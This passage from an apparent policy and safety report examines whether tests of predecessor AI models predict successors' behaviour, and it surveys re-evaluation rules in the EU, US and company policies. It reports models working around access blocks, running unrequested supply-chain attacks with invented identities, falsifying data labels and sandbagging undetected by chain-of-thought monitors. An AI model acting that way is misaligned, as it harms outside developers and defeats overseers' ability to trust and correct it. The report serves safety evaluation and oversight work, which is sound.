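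With thinking on (when the model reasons in text before it acts), the better monitor roughly offsets the model's greater skill, but with thinking off it doesn't. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at evading its current oversight than Mythos Preview was at evading the oversight in place at its release. That is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's internal systems, but it wouldn't apply to a customer who runs Mythos 5.1 with a weaker monitor or none.

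Another part of the case became weaker simply because the model was new. By the time of the August report, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than Mythos 5, so they had had fewer opportunities to notice rare problems. Anthropic thinks its other evidence largely makes up for this. Any replacement model starts with less of this experience, however similar it is to the old one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

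A point release can also fail a test that its predecessor did well on. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, but that in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent with this fault might change files or contact systems that its user never mentioned.

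OpenAI had named this same property as a strength of GPT-6 Astra, which it found better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra is not necessarily worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have used harder tests or a stricter standard, and a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be reliable enough.

The version number suggests that the two models share much of their training, but this is a guess. Composer 2 and 2.5 started from the same checkpoint, whereas Anthropic presents Mythos 5.1 as a new model. Either way, OpenAI could not have learned of the problem from GPT-6 Astra's favourable results. If it had relied on those results instead of testing the new model, it would have had no reason to cancel the October release.

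## Training a successor: from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's most capable public model. OpenAI and outside testers gave both models many of the same tests, so we can see how well Sol's results would have predicted Astra's.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training only in outline. OpenAI filtered a broad mix of data and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a *chain of thought*, text it writes for itself before answering. To improve alignment, OpenAI changed the mix of data in the first stage of training and the grading in the later stage. Astra also worked through examples of how OpenAI's written principles apply to real situations. The training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in many kinds of task, and an automated attacker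 called GPT-Red supplied malicious instructions for Astra to resist.

The card's section on data and training omits the amount of computation used and whether Astra started from any of Sol's weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that sends data through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried mainly about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. If Sol did not share this design, any monitoring tool fitted to Sol's internal activity would probably have to be rebuilt for Astra.

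### Large gains in hacking, small ones in biology

The two models' results on identical tests of ability show how uneven the change was.

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: 226 attacks on real software and hardware | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| CyScenarioBench: 10 long attack scenarios | 6 solved at least once | 9 solved at least once |
| SRE-Bench: 262 programs to reverse engineer, four tries each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
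| Sandbox Bench: 22 pieces of software to break | 1 broken | 10 broken |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble (correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Astra stayed at the lower "High" level in biology, so a forecast that assumed the same rate of progress in both fields would have been wrong about at least one of them.

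Results also depended on how much the testers did to draw out the model's abilities. Irregular ran the first two tests in the table. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that the success rate on FrontierCyber's easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%, but on medium ones only from 15% to 30%. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see one, after giving Astra up to 64 helper agents and its highest reasoning setting. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

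A successor may also have learned the answers to its predecessor's tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a JavaScript engine. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol on these, so memory doesn't explain the whole gain.

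The scaffold can also distort comparisons between generations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's context-management features, but 62.7% with its standard scaffold. Only the 62.7% can be compared fairly with other models' scores on the standard scaffold.

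In a later test, AISI asked the models to take control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that favoured the attacker: disabled safeguards, no security staff to respond, and a configuration error that let the models reach internal services directly. Since both models faced the same network, these conditions matter more for judging real danger than for comparing Sol with Astra.

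The newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, so success rate no longer distinguishes it from GPT-6 Astra. Its median cost per successful run was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Better behaviour in OpenAI's tests

Astra broke rules less often than Sol in almost every behavioural test OpenAI published. The table gives the share of runs or tasks with a failure. OpenAI ran the first three tests without its usual system-level safeguards.

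| Situation | Failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a command as unsafe | Retrying it or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| The system denies access or shows a warning | Working around the restriction | 64% | 19% |
| A forbidden target sits beside a very hard hacking puzzle | Attacking the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board tells the agent to misbehave | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
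| Office tasks, with rules on when to ask for approval | Causing an unintended harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | Serious misaligned action | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The improvement was largest in two tests inspired by a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while working on hard hacking puzzles. The agents had also communicated with one another. OpenAI developed the forbidden-target test after that incident. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to resemble the test, and that the result shows whether general penalties for cheating carry over to an unfamiliar opportunity to cheat.

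Tests based on a predecessor's failures can make its successor look better than it is. They target the old model's known weaknesses, so a new model with just as many weaknesses would look better if its weaknesses were different. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its jailbreak tests, where it expected low scores from Sol and GPT-5.5 because the attack prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

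The past coding tasks are a better guide to ordinary behaviour. OpenAI kept the earlier part of each conversation, had both models write the next turn, and used another language model to simulate the tools. A monitor flagged 73 serious actions by Sol and 34 by Astra, a difference much too large to be chance. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

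### An outside test with the opposite result

Before Astra's release, AISI designed a new simulation for it. The models faced difficult hacking challenges in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Other language models simulated the outside world, so no attack could reach a real system.

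Astra sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, though nobody had asked it to do any of these things. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

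The smallest equal number of runs that gives both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with so few runs ($p \approx 0.006$).

The rate depends heavily on the instructions. In the AISI results that OpenAI published in the system card, Astra misbehaved in this way in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. With more explicit limits, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The 12.0% and the 29.2% presumably come from different versions of the test. The more explicit limits cut the rate by a factor of 30, while the change from Sol to Astra raised it by a factor of less than five.

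Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of real-world danger. However, AISI notes that models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before they acted out of bounds. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

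### Separating tendency from ability

The 29.2% isn't purely a measure of what Astra tends to do, because a model has to start an attack and also be good enough to finish it:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{completion} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The completion rates, 6.3% of runs for Sol and 29.2% for Astra, could reflect a difference in skill or in the tendency to attack. If both models start an attack in 30% of runs, Sol finishes 21% of its attempts and Astra finishes 97%, so they have the same tendency but very different skill. If both instead finish 60% of their attempts, Sol starts an attack in 10.5% of runs and Astra in 48.7%, which would be a large change in tendency.

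To separate willingness from skill, AISI could first count every run with an out-of-scope attempt, whether or not it succeeded. It could then give both models explicit permission to carry out the same attack in a closed simulation, to measure skill alone. Third, it could give both models a ready-made attack that needs no skill and record whether they use it. The assigned task should be impossible in all three tests, since a model that can solve it honestly has less reason to look for another way.

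OpenAI's forbidden-target test comes close to the first of these measures because it counted the attacks a model launched. Astra launched none, which suggests that it isn't more willing than Sol to break rules in every hacking task. It may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone without learning to do the same for outside software projects.

The combined rate is still the right measure for estimating harm, because a failed attack does less damage. It is less useful for predicting the next model, which could be both more skilled and better behaved.

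### Reasoning that reveals less

Developers often use one AI model to check another's chain of thought for signs of misconduct. Tests of this safeguard on Sol poorly predicted how well it would work on Astra.

| Measure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions on how to write its reasoning, OpenAI's test (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
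| Difficulty of maths solved without written reasoning, in human working time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Hidden underperformance that a monitor catches from the reasoning alone | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The first two rows measure control over the chain of thought. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. The third row matters because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. AISI warns that the estimate in that row may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems during training.

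For the last row, OpenAI told both models to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge. When they were told only to sandbag, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they were also told to avoid detection, Sol still revealed the sandbagging in its reasoning, but Astra usually didn't. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if it tried to sandbag in secret.

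This also weakens the evidence about what Astra can do. A low biology score is evidence that Astra lacks an ability only if Astra was trying. OpenAI has not reported Astra sandbagging on dangerous-ability tests without being told to. But with Sol, evaluators could at least have checked its reasoning for the kind of sandbagging in this experiment.

Monitors that also see a model's actions do much better. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack in a version of the forbidden-target test, they caught every attempt. Astra also couldn't hide long calculations inside unrelated reasoning. The remaining danger is therefore mostly in harmful acts that look innocent and need little written thought.

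Lower readability may even explain part of Astra's improvement on the past coding tasks, because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour there by judging the chain of thought. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious actions but only 42% of Astra's. The true numbers would then be

$$\frac{73}{0.90} \approx 81 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{34}{0.42} \approx 81$$

and the improvement would vanish. Such a large gap in detection is probably too pessimistic, but even a smaller one would mean that serious actions fell by less than half. People could check a random sample of unflagged tasks from both models to estimate how much the monitor missed.

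### What Sol's record could have predicted

Sol's record showed what kind of trouble to look for. In July 2026, AISI reported that Sol had tried to cheat in 12.6% of its hacking test runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI also found that agents in another hacking test, which had live internet access, took harmful action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 harmful actions, and Sol took the other two. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. AISI based its supply-chain simulation on incidents of this kind.

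Astra's greater control over what its reasoning reveals was also partly predictable. On OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.5 could control its reasoning 1.7% of the time and Sol 16.1%, so a further rise was likely. But OpenAI found that, unlike in previous models, this ability grew especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

Only tests of Astra could show that it would reach the Critical level in hacking while its biology capability hardly changed, or that it would behave better in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. Astra also failed in a way that Sol never had. It often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a developer who tested an approval system only on them would not have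 found this fault.

### What a successor inherits

A successor can inherit traits from its predecessor through shared weights, if the developer starts from an old checkpoint, or through data, if the old model writes or selects training examples. Developers can inspect such data for harmful content, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a trait can pass through data that has no visible connection to it.

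Researchers told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. The researchers then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

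Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. The researchers made another teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, the method that produces emergent misalignment. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

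The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Qwen2.5, for example, did not pick up the preference when trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, which the researchers attribute to a shared starting point. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, since other models should have been able to pick that up too.

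A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One training step that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

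$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. With different starting weights, the student has a different $J$ and the argument fails. The calculation covers one small step, so it makes the experimental results plausible but doesn't guarantee them for a full training run.

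Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect and found it fragile. It depended mainly on a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different output. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and even rephrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. A developer who mixes data from many sources may therefore see little of the effect, though nobody has shown this for a frontier model's full training.

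OpenAI has not said whether Sol and Astra share a starting point, so it is unclear whether traits could have passed between them through unrelated data. If they don't share one, such transfer is unlikely, but Astra could still have learned Sol's bad habits if Sol wrote training examples that showed them. A developer can reduce the risk of transfer through unrelated data by generating training data with a model that has a different starting point. Recording which model wrote which data also helps, because evaluators then know which model's faults to test for.

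### How much of the work AI systems lead

AI systems already help build their successors. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to play an important part in its own creation, because the team had used early versions to debug training, manage deployment and interpret test results. Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

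Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It is also hard to tell from a percentage which jobs the AI leads. An AI system that speeds up training code has much less influence on a successor's character than one that picks the examples of good behaviour, even though the two jobs might count as the same amount of work.

OpenAI's tests of Astra measure its ability instead of the share of work it does. Astra solved 78% of 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also did better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI nevertheless places Astra below its High level for AI self-improvement. It notes that the small-model task doesn't show that Astra could design and run a frontier training effort.

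### The predecessor as a premise

The evidence for a new model's safety depends partly on the honesty and competence of the people who build and test it. If an older model does some of this work, the evidence also depends on that model's honesty and competence. Some of the evidence on Astra already depends on older models in this way. Sol judged whether the simulated coding sessions looked real and served as the monitor in the tests of how much Astra's reasoning reveals. GPT-5.4 Thinking looked for signs that Astra was reasoning about its graders.

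Sol's record gives some reason for caution. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put both models into a simulated research project on AI welfare. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. A developer who used Sol to label a successor's training data would want to know whether it also falsifies labels in real projects. Apollo finds Astra's low rate only slightly reassuring, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often showed that it knew it was being evaluated.

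None of this suggests that Sol misjudged Astra. Comparing two transcripts is a narrow task with little to gain from cheating, and people can check a sample of the answers. The older model's reliability is harder to check when it writes the training data, designs the tests and grades the results, because a single fault could then both affect the successor and prevent the evaluation from detecting the problem.

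Errors could also build up over generations. If each model's safety case depends on its predecessor and each link has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all of ten links are sound is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

This assumes that the links fail independently and that nobody makes a fresh check along the way. A test that people design and grade themselves, or run with a model from another company, gives evidence that doesn't depend on the earlier links. AISI's simulation provided some of this evidence for Astra. Outside researchers designed it, and it revealed a problem that did not appear in OpenAI's comparison with Sol.

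## Rules that decide when a changed model needs new evaluation

Laws, voluntary codes and company policies all contain rules about when a changed model needs a new risk assessment. Some depend on how much computation the change used, and others on how much difference it made. Computation is easy to measure but often a poor guide to risk. The difference a change made is more relevant to risk, but the developer may have to run the evaluation to find out whether the rule requires it.

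### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

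The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. In principle, the modification has to make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of this, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

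$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

Many modifiers don't know how much computation was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it, they use a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. These fallbacks are usually stricter than the real threshold because they assume that the original model only just qualified for its group. If the original model took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, a modifier who knew that figure could use ten times as much computation as the fallback allows before reaching the threshold.

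The Commission made the threshold relative so that it treats large and small models alike. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters, $P$, times the number of training tokens, $D$. A modification usually leaves $P$ unchanged, so the rule becomes

$$6PD_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6PD_{\text{orig}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,D_{\text{orig}}$$

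A modifier has to train on at least a third as much text as the original developer did. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

A modifier who crosses the threshold with an ordinary model has to document only the changes and the new training data. With a systemic-risk model, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect the risk. The original provider is still left to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which the fine-tuning experiments suggest is often difficult.

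The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

### Updates by the original developer

No compute threshold applies when the original provider changes its own model. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle.

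The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distil models into smaller ones, compress them and merge their weights, which makes it hard to decide what counts as a separate model. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview would therefore count as one model if they came from the same pre-training run, however much their results on hacking tests differed. The provider can't avoid its duties by keeping an update small, but the guidelines don't require it to repeat any particular test after an update, so much depends on what the provider considers adequate. A successor with its own large pre-training run starts a new lifecycle.

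The same edit can come under different rules depending on who makes it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it may be unclear who counts as the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

An AI agent can't be a provider, because the Act reserves that role for people and organisations. If an agent retrained a model as in Irregular's experiment, the organisation running the agent would presumably count as the modifier, even if nobody there knew about the training.

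One rule in the guidelines depends directly on whether earlier evidence still holds. A provider whose model was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP can argue to the Commission that the model still lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again after any substantial change in the facts behind that decision, however little compute was involved.

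### A small edit, measured against the threshold

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in all. One pass through the data takes about

$$C \approx 6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (3\times10^{6}) \approx 1.3\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A third of $10^{25}$ is about 2.6 million times the compute of this edit. To reach it, the company would need almost 8 trillion tokens, or 16 billion examples of this length. Even the lower fallback, a third of $10^{23}$, is about 26,000 times as much as the edit used.

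Yet about 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and, in one of two runs, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rule can also require a new evaluation when none is needed, since a company could train a model on trillions of tokens in another language without making it noticeably more dangerous.

Scaffold edits and saved memories use no training compute, even when they improve a model's performance as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits did.

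Frequent small updates raise another problem because the Commission's rules for modifiers don't specify whether successive modifications add up. A company might modify someone else's model every five hours, as often as Cursor updates Composer. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens and each update used 5 billion, no single update would come close to a third of the original training computation. Ignoring the extra computation that reinforcement learning needs, the updates would together reach a third after 1,000 cycles, or about seven months.

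### What counts as training compute

For systemic-risk models, providers generally have to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A self-training system that tries many candidates and discards most of them would therefore have a higher total than one based only on its final dataset.

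Developers needn't count compute used for evaluations or for training a parent model used in distillation. They can also leave out exploratory research that improves the model only through lessons learnt by *humans*. This last exemption fits poorly with AI-led research. The compute for a failed experiment is exempt if a person runs it and then designs a better training method, but the wording does not clearly cover an AI agent that does the same work and applies the lesson itself. The Commission expects to revise its list as technology changes and could settle this question then.

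### Why regulators use compute

The Commission considers compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, but the best option currently available. A company can estimate compute before training begins, from the size of the model and dataset or from the number of chips and how long they will run. Many small companies modify models, and with a single threshold they can easily see that they probably aren't providers.

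A rule based on behaviour would catch more dangerous edits than one based on compute, but applying it would require testing the model first. Requiring a full evaluation after every fine-tune would be excessive for a company that teaches a model to write in its house style. The compute used for a change seems useful for identifying some changes that clearly need a full evaluation, but it is much less useful for showing that a smaller change doesn't need one. A short set of safety tests would be a better screen for smaller changes.

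### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to such a screen. It lets a developer compare a model with a *safe reference model* for each risk separately. The reference model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also have enough information about the reference model and no other good reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

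The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
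- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

The main benefit for the developer is that it doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly safety report updates that the code otherwise requires for its most capable models. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or apply the full rules.

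The benchmark condition relies on evidence about ability. A lower score is reassuring if the model has lost dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning can also lower a score by spoiling the answer format, and a model may deliberately underperform. The other two conditions cover changes in tendencies, and they depend on what the developer knows or can foresee. The models that behaved well in ordinary conversation but badly when asked for code-like answers could meet all three conditions, because a developer who hadn't tried the right prompts wouldn't know of any difference.

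The code covers changes that use no training compute. A developer must update its safety report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after the model gets further training, new tools or more computation for answering. If the cause is a deliberate change by the developer to a model already on the market, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This requirement suits a planned scaffold update much better than a note that an agent writes to itself during a task.

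### American state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

The law doesn't define that phrase. Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to explain in a published safety framework how they decide that a modification is substantial enough for a new report. Their definition can cover changes to tools and scaffolds, which a compute threshold would miss, or be so narrow that few updates qualify. Publishing it at least lets outsiders check whether the company follows it, and the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

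The law doesn't cover a customer who fine-tunes such a model on 6,000 examples, because it applies only to those who have themselves used, or plan to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers must describe how they manage the risk that such a model gets around human oversight and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. A law that applied only to public releases would not cover a research agent that retrains models inside a laboratory.

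### How company policies have moved away from compute

The three best-known company policies all once used *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computation, using it doubles effective compute.

| Company and policy | Earlier trigger for new tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways to draw out abilities |
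| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023 version) | More than twice the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2024 version) | Six times the effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning, as a target |

The time limits in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies addressed a weakness of the compute trigger, because better fine-tuning can make a model more capable with very little computation. But a model that changes every few hours could change many times before a six-month limit required a new evaluation.

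Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around periodic risk reports that cover several models. When it releases a model between reports, it can check which parts of the existing argument have become weaker, as it did for Claude Mythos 5.1. This accounts for weaker evidence as well as new abilities, but it depends on the company noticing which of its assumptions no longer hold.

The current policy also has a threshold for the pace of research. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A few days later, METR published a study estimating that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that METR's public report was heavily redacted and that Anthropic's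 spending on compute had grown even faster. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from AI, which the threshold depends on.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't address. This includes incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability and important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. It also includes significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A scaffold edit can therefore require a new assessment. But OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only if it runs some tests on updates it thinks are minor.

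Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. An update that makes a model more willing to break rules but leaves its performance unchanged might not trigger a new assessment, because the trigger is based on performance. The two companies' frameworks would probably treat a new harness for an old model similarly if it greatly increased the model's abilities, but less predictably if it changed only the model's behaviour.

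### Approving changes in advance

The manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as each passes the agreed tests.

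The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on changes to AI-based medical software describes software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still detecting as many real emergencies. An update that does this in the agreed tests can go ahead. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before advertising that use, because the original plan doesn't cover it.

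A plan for a coding agent might allow its developer to retrain the weights on user feedback every day. Each new version would need to solve at least as many programming tasks and refuse at least as many harmful requests as the version the regulator approved, and stay within its permissions in a fixed set of simulated jobs. The developer would withhold some tests from the training process and restore the last approved version if a new version failed any test. The plan would not cover giving the agent access to a new tool or permission to edit the tests.

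This approach can cope with fast updates because the regulator reviews the procedure once instead of reviewing every version. Comparing each version with the approved version also prevents many small losses from adding up unnoticed.

The plan works best when the developer can predict what might go wrong. This is harder for a general model with thousands of uses than for software that only monitors patients, and few plans would have anticipated emergent misalignment. A regulator could partly address this by allowing only narrow changes at first and requiring broad behavioural tests as well as tests of the intended improvement.

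The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. If such a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The same rule could apply to general-purpose agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, provided the plan specifies which files they may edit.

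### Proposals for AI systems that improve AI

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes four safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. These companies should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even if agents do the work. The companies should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing resources, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Finally, they should quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research, and protect their critical software from theft by people or AI systems.

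The safeguards apply to the research process, so they cover even tiny training runs. Monitoring for unauthorised runs could have caught the replacement in Irregular's experiment, although a fine-tune that uses so little computation would be easy to overlook among a large company's legitimate jobs. The proposal doesn't specify which evaluations to repeat after an authorised change.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is trying to define when stronger rules should apply. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, its AI security director, Krystal Jackson, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.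 IST is working with developers and researchers on guidance.

A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), suggests concrete levels based on what the AI system does:

| Role of the AI system | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary help with research | No extra restrictions |
| Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| Forming its own hypotheses and changing its structure | Limited resources and permissions, compulsory external tests |
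| Doing most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous auditing |
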